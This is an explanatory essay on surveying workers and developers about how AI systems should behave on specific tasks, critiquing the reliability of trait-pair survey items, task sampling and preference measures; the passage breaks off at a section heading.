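# Asking people how an AI system should behave on a task, and how far to trust their answers

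## What is being asked, and what would make an answer reliable

The designers of an AI system decide how it behaves as well as what it can do. An assistant may answer bluntly or politely, follow a template or depart from it, explain each step or give only the result. One way to settle such questions is to ask the workers who will use the system, the developers who build it, and the members of the public its output reaches. Researchers have done this with surveys, interviews, written instructions and ratings of sample responses. How far the answers can be trusted is a separate question, which psychologists and economists were debating long before anyone asked people about chatbots.

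A lawyer who asks an AI assistant to draft part of a lease will probably want the familiar clause, in wording that courts have already interpreted, with a short warning where the draft departs from the client's instructions. Pleasantries slow her down. The engineer who builds the assistant has to serve thousands of lawyers he will never meet, along with people who are not lawyers, and his employer may face a complaint if the assistant is rude or a claim if it sends out an incomplete form. Courtesy and strict checks therefore look like good engineering to him. But a strict check that rejects a valid, unusual document is an obstacle to a lawyer with a filing deadline that day.

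Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, found this kind of contrast across many occupations. Workers tended to prefer straightforward, tolerant and practical systems, while developers intended to build polite, strict and imaginative ones. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that fear of liability may explain some of the strictness, and that strict settings in legal work may prevent wrongful disclosures but cause missed statutory deadlines.

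A lawyer also needs different things from an AI system on different tasks. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) say that drafting a contract calls for precision, whereas brainstorming calls for exploratory output even if some of it is wrong. For "drafting a case", their survey offered respondents a scale between an imaginative system that brings new ideas and a practical one that follows familiar approaches. A lawyer could sensibly answer either way, depending on whether she had a routine claim or a difficult appeal in mind.

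### The terms

A *trait* is a describable way an AI system behaves, such as being practical, strict, warm or explainable. A *task* is a specific piece of work, such as drafting a lease, not a whole occupation, such as lawyer. A *trait pair* is a survey item that puts two opposite traits, such as practical and imaginative, at the ends of one scale. Many survey items in this field take this form. A *stakeholder* is anyone with an interest in how the system behaves. For an assistant that drafts a lease, stakeholders include the lawyer, the engineer, the partner who buys the firm's licence, and the tenant who signs the lease but never sees the assistant.

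A *stated preference* is what a person says she wants when asked, and a *revealed preference* is what her choices or ratings of actual options imply she wants. If the lawyer ticks "practical" but then picks the more inventive of two draft clauses four times out of five, her revealed preference differs from her stated one.

A revealed preference may not be what a person really wants, because people reward things in a response that they would not defend on reflection. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites studies in which raters judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were and favoured responses that agreed with their own views. An *endorsed preference*, by contrast, is what a person still wants after reflection and with knowledge of the consequences. The lawyer might or might not go back to "practical" after learning how an inventive clause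 fared in a dispute.

Few studies come close to measuring endorsed preferences. *PRISM*, a public dataset from late 2023 that several later studies use, includes short essays in which participants told an AI system how to behave. The essays average 40 words, and the median participant finished the whole survey of about twenty questions in 13 minutes. The essays are good evidence of what people say first, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyzes them, accordingly treats them as "top of mind" preferences that recent news could have influenced.

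Finally, *acceptance* means using a system in practice and continuing to use it. Approval in a survey does not count, because a firm's lawyers may all speak well of an assistant and still draft by hand.

### From warmth and competence to tasks

Describing machines by their traits comes from research on how people judge each other. Fiske and colleagues (2006) reviewed that research in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* and argued that people everywhere judge others on two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth covers perceived intent, including friendliness, sincerity and trustworthiness, while competence covers perceived ability, including skill and intelligence. In the nine studies of *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) found that people apply both dimensions to AI systems. Participants saw a system as warmer when its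 interests aligned with human ones, and as more competent when it operated without human oversight.

Engineers had mostly evaluated cooperative AI agents by task performance. The same three researchers objected in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) that these scores can hide differences in how far people trust an agent and whether they like working with it. The two dimensions are still useful for studying trust. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026) had 400 US residents play a trust game, an experiment in which one player decides how far to rely on another. Participants trusted AI partners less than human ones, especially when the partner seemed cold.

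Two dimensions are not enough to work out how a system should draft a lease, because they summarise how people feel about a machine and leave out what the work requires. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, included the job's requirements in their model. They note that Americans think a doctor must be both warm and competent but don't require warmth of a manager, so the same machine may suit one job and not the other. They had people rate eight traits twice, once for how far someone good at a given job should have them and once for how far AI could have them, and related the mismatch to people's fear of AI in that job.

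That question is about fitness for a job, but a designer needs to know how people want the system to behave. A respondent can believe that a good judge must be warm, and that AI could be warm, without wanting a warm program to sort her court filings. Ranjit and colleagues turned to the design question by asking about tasks instead of professions. They kept the eight traits, added four more (creativity, empathy, explainability and openness to challenge), and asked how an AI system should behave on each of 171 tasks.

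This last stage of the history relies on few independent samples. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues drew their workers and developers from the survey by Ranjit and colleagues. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) very likely uses the same respondents, since it reports the same totals of 202 workers and 171 tasks in 22 occupations. Agreement among these papers about what workers want is therefore not replication.

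### Three meanings of "reliable"

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues call an AI system *misaligned* when it performs a task with traits that differ from those workers would have preferred. By that definition, a mistaken survey answer leads to a mistaken verdict about the system. "Reliable" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

One is *agreement between raters*: do different people who know the task give it similar ratings? The usual statistic is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated and not from disagreement among the raters. In its simplest form,

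ICC = variance between the things rated ÷ (variance between the things rated + variance among raters of the same thing).

A value near 1 means that the raters are nearly interchangeable, and a value near 0 means that an answer depends almost wholly on whom the researcher happened to ask. Ranjit and colleagues report an average of 0.63 for both workers and developers, which they call moderate or moderate-to-good. Two workers who both knew a task well still differed by about one point, on average, on a five-point scale. The workers' figure appears to cover the whole questionnaire, most of which concerned how meaningful the tasks felt, so it only indirectly measures how much they agree about traits.

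Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong, though. Two lawyers who differ on whether an assistant should be blunt may both be reporting their preferences accurately, unlike two people who read different temperatures off the same thermometer. Low agreement then shows that lawyers' preferences vary, so no single default will please them all and they need a setting they can change.

Another meaning is *test-retest reliability*, how closely the same person's answers agree when a researcher asks again later. If the lawyer chooses "practical" in March and "imaginative" in June, a system designed around the March answer no longer matches what she says she wants. The designer then needs to know why the answer changed. The lawyer may have learned something from three months of use, in which case the June answer is better, or she may have been guessing both times.

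The third is *predictive validity*, how well an answer predicts a later choice or behaviour. Studying it requires both the answer and the later behaviour from the same people. Chen and colleagues used the *PRISM* data, in which 1,396 participants first said how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. When answers only weakly predict behaviour, the result is hard to interpret. People may not know what moves them, or their priorities may change from one request to the next. The researcher may also have measured the wrong thing, for instance by counting words to capture "concise" when readers mean something closer to "no padding".

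The stability of people's answers limits how well those answers can predict behaviour. In classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, the correlation between an answer and a behaviour can on average be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If an answer has a test-retest reliability of 0.5, its correlation with even a perfectly measured behaviour will average at most about 0.71. Stable answers may still predict nothing. If every lawyer in a firm says "precise" this year and next, agreement and stability are perfect, but the answers cannot show which lawyer will prefer which draft because they are all the same.

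### Preferences made while answering

All three tests are easiest to interpret if the person had a preference before being asked, but many psychologists think people often don't. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people frequently build a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. His best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets. One bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The other, a long shot, gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each is worth nine chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among players who had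 chosen the safer bet, 87% still priced the long shot higher.

Slovic favours the explanation that the form of the answer steers attention. Because a price is an amount of money, people pricing a gamble start from the money they could win, while people choosing between gambles look more at the odds. A similar effect appears outside gambling. Offered two road-safety programmes, 67% of respondents chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. People give the more important attribute more weight when they choose than when they adjust a number. If this carries over to AI traits, a lawyer may pick between two drafts on accuracy alone, but also give weight to tone and speed when setting sliders for twelve traits.

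The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the gambling studies and designed experiments to discredit the studies, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So the claim has limits, and Slovic himself applies it to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. A lawyer who has worked with a drafting assistant every day for a year probably has views about it before a researcher asks, while a respondent imagining such an assistant for the first time may not. According to Simon et al. (2008), people are often unsure of their preferences and change them while deciding.

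If a question helps to construct the answer, asking it again in the same words may produce the same answer, so a high test-retest figure will partly reflect the wording. A stricter test is to change the format and see whether the preference stays the same. An endorsed preference is also better understood as one that a person constructs under good conditions, with time, information and a view of the alternatives, than as a hidden fact that careful questioning uncovers. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic said that designers of surveys on the value of the environment should work as architects, not as archaeologists. That role gives designers influence over the answers. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised the same worry about doctors who help patients choose a treatment. He said that if doctors are helping to construct the preference, they should do so knowingly and without taking over.

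### Who uses the answers

Product teams use people's answers to set defaults. Ranjit and colleagues recommend that work tools start with plain, concise answers and include a control for anyone who wants more politeness or detail, with different defaults for different sectors. A product team can tolerate some inconsistency in individuals' answers because it is building for a group. It needs an average that would be much the same with other respondents, and some idea of how many people that average doesn't suit.

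People who train language models use both revealed and stated preferences. They train models on people's ratings of concrete responses, which reveal preferences, and they use settings pages and custom instructions to let each user state what she wants in general terms. Personalisation requires the most reliable answers, because each answer must still hold for that user next month, on a request she has not yet made.

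Employers, usually together with vendors and technical teams, decide which tasks go to AI and which system to buy. Ranjit and colleagues point out that this often happens before workers have had any say. Employers want staff to accept the system and use it, so a survey in which staff approve of an assistant is of little use to them if the licences go unused.

Before a system is introduced, worker representatives could use the same survey in formal consultation or collective bargaining as evidence of what their members want. The endorsed preference matters more there than it does for a default that anyone can switch off, because an agreement may bind people for years. A reply that someone gave in a few minutes, about a tool she had never used, is weak support for such an agreement.

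## Choosing the tasks, the respondents and the wording

How far we can trust people's answers depends partly on how researchers choose the tasks, find the respondents and write the questions. Later analysis can rarely repair a bad choice in any of these steps. The survey by Ranjit and colleagues is worth examining closely because they documented their preparation in detail and other researchers have already built on the answers.

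### From 18,796 tasks to 171

The tasks came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 923 occupations through 18,796 short statements of what workers do. It also records how often workers perform each task. Ranjit and colleagues reduced the list in four steps.

To find computer work, the researchers first used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to judge whether each occupation mainly involves using a computer and whether a worker could complete each task on one. When they inspected the results, they found that this filter had excluded some occupations in nursing and education, two fields that many people expect AI to affect. They therefore exempted 427 occupations from the filter by hand, which left 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. The exemptions also let in work that nobody does on a computer, such as the work of dancers, restaurant cooks and taxi drivers, and surgery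 to prepare a mouth for dental implants.

Ranjit and colleagues made the next cut because they planned to recruit respondents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Researchers on Prolific can select participants by "work function", such as legal or marketing. The team matched O*NET occupations to 21 of these functions and dropped the occupations without a match, which left 4,473 tasks in 209 occupations. This removed judges, police officers and taxi drivers for a reason unrelated to AI or to the importance of their work. The functions are also broad. "Legal" covers lawyers, paralegals and people who teach law, who may want different things from an assistant that drafts leases.

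To keep the survey short enough to finish, the researchers then took at most ten tasks from each occupation, 2,078 in all. They favoured tasks that workers do often and that score high on an index of exposure to AI, which earlier researchers had built from patents. Both preferences suit a study of everyday work that AI might change. But favouring frequent tasks removes rare ones, and a system's manner may matter most in some of those. A lawyer may review leases every day and argue an appeal once a year, and she is more likely to want an imaginative assistant for the appeal.

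In the last filtering step, Ranjit and colleagues kept only tasks that at least three participants said they were "very familiar" or "extremely familiar" with, because people who don't know a task can only speculate about it. This removed 92% of the remaining tasks, a larger share than any earlier step, and left 171 tasks from 22 of the 209 occupations. But whether a task was kept depended on who happens to use Prolific, so a task that every neurologist performs daily would be dropped if only two neurologists took part.

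Ranjit and colleagues call their tasks representative, meaning that the tasks fall into economic sectors in roughly the same proportions as in official labour statistics. But the 171 tasks cover only 12 of O*NET's 22 sectors, and a similar spread across sectors doesn't make the tasks within a sector typical. The researchers point out that specialised and licensed work dropped out when respondents did not know it well. The survey can describe how people want AI to behave on 171 common tasks, most of them chosen for high exposure to AI, but not what American workers want in general.

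A team designing one product doesn't need national coverage, so it can choose tasks that better suit its purpose. It could list everything lawyers do with the drafting tool, including the yearly appeal, and then deliberately sample a mix of frequent, rare, routine and risky tasks.

### The people who answered

The 202 workers lived in the United States, and the researchers paid them $11 an hour. The researchers used a preliminary survey to select people who worked in one of the 21 functions, passed attention checks (questions that catch people who click without reading) and said they knew at least one task in their occupation very well. Ranjit and colleagues warn that people on Prolific tend to be comfortable with technology, and that low-wage and non-digital work may be underrepresented. The pay probably also deterred the busiest lawyers.

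A lawyer who drafts leases knows which clauses cause disputes and how much checking she can realistically do. She may not know what it is like to work all day with a strict assistant, because she was screened for familiarity with the task, not for experience with AI. She also can't easily tell what downsides a trait would have, such as whether stricter checks would make the system slower. Her familiarity with the task is self-reported, and people on a paid platform have a reason to overstate it. Adding a question that only a practitioner could answer would be an easy way to guard against this.

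The paper calls 197 of its respondents developers, but they were selected as technical people who use AI and did not need to have built an AI system. They used AI at least once a week, held a non-managerial job in coding, technical writing or systems administration, and worked mainly in engineering or research. Most had roles in software, data, IT infrastructure or machine learning. Each developer rated ten tasks from the workers' list and did not need to be familiar with any of them, so a software engineer could be asked how an AI system should behave when helping to draft a will.

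Engineers have a better idea than workers of how software fails, which behaviour is easy to build and what product teams are likely to demand. But an engineer who has never worked on a legal product has no design plans for one to report, so her answer is a guess about what she would do if she had the job.

Later users of the data have overlooked this. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues describe the same 197 people as developers building AI systems for those tasks. They then studied news reports of workplace incidents in which, by their analysis, an AI system had shown a trait that workers did not want. They attributed about three-quarters of these incidents to developers because the surveyed developers had favoured the unwanted trait for that task. But respondents did not need to have worked on any of the systems involved, so the match shows only that engineers on Prolific favoured a trait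 that a failed system had shown, not that its makers chose the trait deliberately.

The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to their jobs. The workers were on average 43 years old and 62% were women, while the developers averaged 37 and 28% were women. If older people or women want different things from AI, some of the difference between the two groups' average ratings comes from age or gender rather than from building software. The published employment figures can't separate these influences, because the percentages add up to about 82 for workers and 109 for developers.

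The survey left out some stakeholders. The screening kept managers out of the developer group, although managers usually help to decide how a firm uses AI, and the survey recruited nobody as a client, patient, pupil or tenant. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues discuss an incident that shows why this matters. Amazon used an automated system to manage its Flex delivery drivers, and the system fired people largely on the basis of punctuality data. The researchers compared this system with the one human resources workers said they wanted, which would explain its decisions and be open to challenge. They did not survey drivers, the people who lost their jobs. Drivers might have agreed with the human resources staff about explanations but cared more about reaching a person who could reverse the decision.

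The number of people who rate each task matters, as well as who they are. Two workers rating the same item differed by about one point on average, as the previous section reported. If ratings are roughly normal, the average difference between two of them is 1.13 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 0.9. The average of three workers then has a standard error of 0.9 ÷ √3, or about 0.5 points. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues call a task misaligned when workers' and developers' averages differ by more than 0.5. With three workers and the eleven or twelve developers that an average task received, a gap that large would appear by chance about four times in ten even if the two groups held identical views. This estimate is rough because the one-point figure covers the workers' whole questionnaire. Averages over a sector are more reliable because they pool many tasks, but setting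 a default for one task takes about twenty workers to bring the standard error down to 0.2.

### The twelve trait pairs

Every respondent rated twelve statements about how an AI system should behave on the task. The table gives the two ends of each statement and shows which traits came from Dong and colleagues and which Ranjit and colleagues added. The item numbers start at 34 because the workers' questionnaire opened with 33 questions on other matters.

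| Item | Intended trait | Agreeing means the system should... | Disagreeing means it should... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q34 (added) | creativity | handle more complex work | handle routine work |
| Q35 (added) | empathy | focus more on addressing human needs and emotions | focus on "just data handling" |
| Q36 (added) | explainability | make fast, automatic decisions without explanation | make decisions that are easy for people to understand |
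| Q37 (added) | openness to challenge | "be open to challenge or treat the decision as final" | (unclear) |
| Q38 (Dong) | fair | adjust based on the individual it's helping | treat everyone the same |
| Q39 (Dong) | warm | show warmth and care | remain neutral and business-like |
| Q40 (Dong) | sincere | be polite even if that means not being fully honest | be sincere and straightforward |
| Q41 (Dong) | tolerant | be strict and follow the rules exactly | be tolerant and open-minded |
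| Q42 (Dong) | competent | be fast and simple even if less perfect | be highly skilled and precise |
| Q43 (Dong) | determined | be determined and persistent | be flexible and willing to change course |
| Q44 (Dong) | intelligent | show comprehensiveness, deep understanding and insight | keep things simple and straightforward |
| Q45 (Dong) | imaginative | be imaginative and bring new ideas | stay practical and follow familiar approaches |

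A trait pair works only if a reasonable person could want either end. The practical/imaginative and warm/business-like pairs meet this condition, but several others don't.

The politeness item (Q40) has the most serious fault, because a respondent can choose politeness only by accepting some dishonesty. A lawyer who wants a courteous assistant that always tells her when a lease lacks a clause can't say so on this item. She will probably disagree with the statement, because an unreported omission is worse for her than bad manners. The researcher will then count her as someone who prefers bluntness, although her rating is mainly about honesty. The problem affects one of the survey's best-known conclusions, that workers want straightforward systems and developers want polite ones. A developer who agreed may have accepted white lies, or may have responded to the word "polite" and paid little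 attention to the rest.

The two speed items have a different fault, because their wording gives a drawback only for speed. Q42 pairs speed with imperfection but doesn't mention that skill and precision might mean a longer wait or a higher price. Q36 pairs speed with getting no explanation at all. Many systems can answer quickly and explain themselves, so that choice is partly artificial too. Most people will reject the option with the stated drawback, which makes later results hard to interpret. In the incident study, the most common complaint was that a system had been "basic" when workers wanted it "precise". This applied to 58.8% of the cases in which a task appeared in an incident with an unwanted trait. Few workers would ever have asked for less perfect work, and nearly any mistake by an AI system can count as less perfect work, so the high figure may owe more to the wording than to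 anything specific about workers' needs.

Q37 joins two opposites with "or" and has a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so the respondent can't tell which of them she would be agreeing with. Ranjit and colleagues coded high ratings as a wish for openness to challenge. They also list this trait among those on which workers and developers largely agree, but confusion could produce the same result. If both groups answer more or less at random, both averages move towards the middle of the scale and the gap between them shrinks.

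Some items don't measure the trait in their label. The creativity item is about how difficult the system's assigned work is, which is a decision about dividing labour rather than about behaviour. The fairness item contrasts adjusting to individuals with treating everyone equally, and people defend both as fair. In the empathy item, the word "just" makes the alternative sound inferior.

The researchers piloted the questions for clarity, but a stricter pilot would ask a few lawyers to explain each item in their own words and give an example of a system at each end of the scale. Lawyers trying to describe a system at the "strongly disagree" end of Q37 would soon notice the problem with that item.

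### Rewriting the politeness item

Q40 needs to become two items, one about tone and one about honesty. Each should name behaviour that an observer could check in a transcript of the system's output, because words like "polite" and "sincere" leave people to imagine their own examples. For the lawyer's drafting assistant, the items might read:

- **Tone.** The assistant finds an error in your draft. Should it state the error in its first sentence, or open with a courteous remark and then state the error?
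- **Honesty.** The assistant finds an error that you would prefer not to hear about. Should it tell you anyway, or leave the error out unless you ask?

The assistant reports the error at both ends of the tone item, so the lawyer's answer can't reflect her view on honesty. She can now ask for both courtesy and full disclosure, which is probably what many people want. Two readers can also check whether a given response opened with a courtesy and whether it mentioned the error, so researchers can compare what she asked for with the responses she later prefers.

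The drawback of separate items is that respondents never have to choose, so they may ask for everything, and a designer learns little from a list of twelve desirable traits. Forcing a choice makes sense where the conflict is real, as it often is between a thorough answer and a quick one. Each option should then state its disadvantage. A busy lawyer might want either "a draft in ten seconds that you must check line by line" or "a draft in ten minutes that you need only skim". Courtesy and honesty conflict only occasionally, and an item that forces people to choose between them measures a conflict the researcher introduced.

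### Agreement, order and the middle of the scale

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever its content, which survey researchers call agreement bias, or acquiescence. It is a particular risk here because respondents answered on a scale of agreement and every item put a particular kind of system at the "agree" end. Someone who agreed with everything would appear to want an assistant that is polite, strict, determined and imaginative. These are the four traits that Ranjit and colleagues attribute to developers where they differ most from workers. If developers simply agreed more readily than workers, they would have produced the same profile even if the two groups held the same views about AI.

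However, agreement bias can't explain the whole pattern. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues list nine traits on which developers most often differed from workers. Six are at the "agree" end (basic, fast, complex, strict, imaginative and determined), but tolerant, generalised and apathetic are at the other. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that developers want stricter systems, but in their sector averages, which rely on ratings generated by a language model, workers in education, management and community service have the stricter scores. Either the coding or the conclusion seems to be reversed.

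Two items in the questionnaire can be used to test for agreement bias. Agreeing with Q42 means wanting a system that is fast and simple, and agreeing with Q44 means wanting depth instead of simplicity, so strongly agreeing with both is nearly a contradiction. Ranjit and colleagues have published the human ratings, so other researchers could count how often this happened in each group. In a new survey, it would be better to replace the agreement scale with one that has a trait at each end, and to swap the ends for half of the respondents. If swapping the ends changes the average, the difference measures the bias.

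It isn't certain which wording people saw. Ranjit and colleagues describe ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues quote the item on drafting a case as a question about "to what extent" the system should be imaginative, and "strongly agree" isn't a sensible answer to that. Such details matter if, as Slovic argued, people partly construct their preferences while answering.

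Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. Workers rated 45 statements about a task, and only the last 12 concerned AI traits. The other 33 covered whether the task felt pointless, gave them freedom, called for new ideas and required them to respond to other people's emotions. Developers received only the 12 trait items. If the workers answered in the numbered order, they had just spent several minutes thinking about emotion and creativity in their job when they had to say whether an AI system should be warm or imaginative, and they were also more tired. Some of the difference between workers' and developers' ratings could therefore come from the questionnaire. Giving half of the workers the trait items first would show how much, and shuffling the 12 items would prevent any one of them from always affecting the answer to the same next item.

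The middle of a five-point scale is also ambiguous. A lawyer who marks 3 between tolerant and strict may want something halfway, have no opinion, not understand the item, or think that it depends on the document. Ranjit and colleagues label the middle of this item "fair" in their analysis, which is a fourth trait rather than a neutral point. Removing the middle forces people with no preference to pick a side. It may be better to keep the middle for a balance of the two traits and offer "it depends" and "no preference" as separate answers. "It depends" is useful to a designer because it suggests that the behaviour should be adjustable.

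### Words that users choose themselves

All twelve pairs came from earlier research, so the survey could only measure preferences about traits researchers had already thought of. The alternative is to collect the words people use without prompting. Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020) did this for voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*. The psycholexical approach comes from research on human personality. Its premise is that people eventually coin words for the differences that matter to them, so a language contains a usable list of traits.

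The researchers gathered adjectives in three ways. In an online survey, 135 people each gave five adjectives for a voice assistant. In a laboratory, 30 people used each of three assistants for seven tasks, such as sending a message or asking for a joke, and afterwards described each assistant's personality. The researchers also extracted adjectives from 30,000 app-store reviews and checked by hand whether each described the assistant or something else, such as the reviewer's mood.

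The three methods yielded 626 different adjectives, of which 493 came from only one method and 28 from all three. People who had just used an assistant offered more pleasant words, including "likeable" and "jolly". Reviewers, who often write when something has gone wrong, supplied "clunky", "laggy" and "temperamental". A trait list therefore depends on how researchers collect it, even when every word comes from users, and researchers who rely on interviews alone will miss much of what people complain about.

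Völkel and colleagues added an established list of 339 adjectives for human personality, then removed slang, ambiguous words and synonyms, which left 349 adjectives. They kept only the positive word from pairs such as "honest" and "dishonest", because people easily misread negations. Another 744 people then rated how typical each adjective was of an assistant they had used. The adjectives appeared in random order. The scale had four points and no middle option, because earlier research had found that respondents interpret "neither" in different ways.

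The researchers used factor analysis to find groups of adjectives whose ratings rose and fell together across respondents. The ten groups they found did not match the five broad traits that psychologists commonly use to describe people. One group, named "artificial", contains words such as "robotic", "intrusive" and "monitoring". None of the twelve trait pairs corresponds to it, although a lawyer with confidential files might care a great deal whether an assistant feels intrusive.

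The ratings also cast some doubt on trait pairs as a format. Respondents' scores for the "confrontational" and "approachable" groups were almost uncorrelated (0.08). If these were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation should be strongly negative. Agreement bias may have hidden part of the opposition, since people who call every adjective "typical" push all the correlations upwards. Still, researchers should check that users see two traits as opposites before putting them at the ends of one scale.

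Relying on users' own words has limits. Völkel and colleagues asked what assistants are like, not what they should be like for a given task. Those assistants mostly played music and told jokes, and the study took place years before people used chatbots to draft contracts. Over two thirds of the adjectives in the online survey came from a single person each, so the long list overstates how much vocabulary people share. Users also rarely name a trait they have never encountered. Probably no one described Alexa as open to challenge, because it made few decisions worth challenging, but that trait matters when a system recommends whom to dismiss.

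The two approaches therefore work best together. A team could ask lawyers to describe the last few times an assistant helped or annoyed them, group the words they use, and then add traits the team has a specific reason to ask about, such as explainability. The lawyers' words would also make the items for those added traits easier to judge, for example by replacing "explainable" with "shows which precedent it copied the clause from".

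### One line, several scenes

Even a well-worded trait item can give misleading answers if respondents have different situations in mind. Each O*NET task is a single line, and some are broad. One statement for lawyers covers preparing, drafting and reviewing documents ranging from wills and leases to patent applications. A lawyer who pictures a grieving family may want warmth, while one who pictures a patent claim may want only precision. The researcher would treat both answers as ratings of the same task.

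When a question doesn't specify the task, respondents may picture different ones, which can make their ratings misleading. Suppose six lawyers rate how imaginative an assistant should be. Three picture a routine lease and answer 2, and three picture a difficult appeal and answer 4. All six might give the same answers if asked about the same case, but the spread makes them seem to disagree about AI, and the average of 3 makes them seem indifferent. A designer who trusted the average would build a moderately imaginative assistant that suits neither job.

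Ranjit and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried to limit it by recruiting people who perform the tasks. This prevents wild guesses but may not make the scenes they picture more alike, because experts draw on their own practice, and a patent lawyer's practice has little in common with a family lawyer's. The researchers also argue that different interpretations cannot have mattered much, because a language model's ratings agreed well with the human ones. That argument is weak, because the model was given the same vague line, and its ratings can match the human average even if every rater pictured a different scene. One case they report is evidence against it. For a task of reviewing and recording survey data, the model interpreted the work as routine and clerical, while human raters thought of a job that needs new ideas and sometimes moral judgment. The researchers considered both readings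 reasonable.

The obvious remedy is to describe a specific situation. Instead of "draft legal documents", the item can say that a commercial landlord needs a standard five-year lease by tomorrow morning and that the lawyer will read the draft before it goes out. The description should specify whatever is likely to change the answer, such as the stakes, the deadline, the reader and whether anyone checks the output. Each answer then covers less of the task, so the researcher needs several situations for each one, though respondents' time limits how many. If the item must be a one-line task, respondents can write a sentence about the case they have in mind before giving any ratings. If lawyers who wrote about leases give different ratings from those who wrote about appeals, the researcher has found that a single O*NET task covers two different tasks.

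## Making people trade one trait against another

A lawyer who rates each trait separately can ask for all of them. Researchers can try to work out her priorities from those ratings, or ask questions that make her choose between traits.

### Nearly everything is important

The problem appears on a large scale in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023. Participants first completed a survey in which, for each of several traits, they moved a slider between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" under a statement such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". The software recorded the position as a number from 0 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores.

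The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about a controversial subject. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect" and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Afterwards, they rated how much each trait had mattered in their choice. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway the ratings. The task took 70 minutes on average and produced 8,011 conversations.

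The highest-rated traits had similar average ratings. Among the participants whom Chen and colleagues analysed, helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7 and fluency 86.8, while individual answers to each item had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 points. With so many respondents, the 2.8-point gap between helpfulness and fluency is probably not chance, but a designer can't tell from these ratings whether people would accept clumsier sentences in return for more reliable facts. The sliders were more informative about matching the user's own values, a trait that people disagree on. It averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

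Ratings can work better with a different list and scale. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) had 802 Microsoft employees rate qualities that might make an AI tool great to work with. During piloting, the researchers added "detrimental to have" as the lowest option, so that someone who objects to a warm AI could call warmth harmful rather than just unimportant. The share of people who called a quality very important or essential ranged from 38% to 96%. Much of that spread probably comes from the list, which had 75 qualities and included contested ones such as empathy and friendliness. A designer can use this kind of survey to decide what to leave out, but it is less useful when two popular traits conflict.

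### Relative priorities

Researchers who already have a set of bunched ratings can try to repair them afterwards. A person's *relative priority* for a trait is how important she rates it compared with her own average:

relative priority = (her rating of the trait − her mean rating) ÷ the standard deviation of her ratings.

Suppose a lawyer rates the seven *PRISM* traits as in the second column below, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. Her rating of 85 for fluency becomes (85 − 80) ÷ 10 = 0.5, and her 60 for values becomes −2. A second lawyer, in the third column, thinks every trait is very important. Her ratings have a mean of 96 and a standard deviation of 2.

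| Trait | First lawyer | Second lawyer | Relative priority of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 90 | 98 | +1.0 |
| Helpfulness | 90 | 98 | +1.0 |
| Fluency | 85 | 97 | +0.5 |
| Safety | 85 | 97 | +0.5 |
| Creativity | 75 | 95 | −0.5 |
| Diversity | 75 | 95 | −0.5 |
| Values | 60 | 92 | −2.0 |

The calculation corrects for people who use only the top of a scale. The two lawyers put the traits in the same order, and now their numbers match. But the calculation also removes the size of the differences. The first lawyer rated factuality and values 30 points apart, so she probably meant to distinguish them. The second rated them six points apart, and on a slider without numbers, a gap that small may only reflect where her hand stopped. Dividing by a small standard deviation makes that gap look like a firm opinion.

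In the full *PRISM* survey, 37 participants gave all seven traits the same rating, so their standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined for them. Chen and colleagues had 33 of these participants in their sample and had to exclude them from every analysis of relative priorities. These people may have cared strongly about all seven traits or about none, or may have wanted to finish quickly.

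Relative priorities also depend on which traits are on the list. A person's scores always sum to zero, so they can't all be high, and adding an eighth trait would change the other seven. Rescaling also leaves the first lawyer's tie between factuality and helpfulness in place, because she never had to choose between them.

### Ranking, and picking the best and worst

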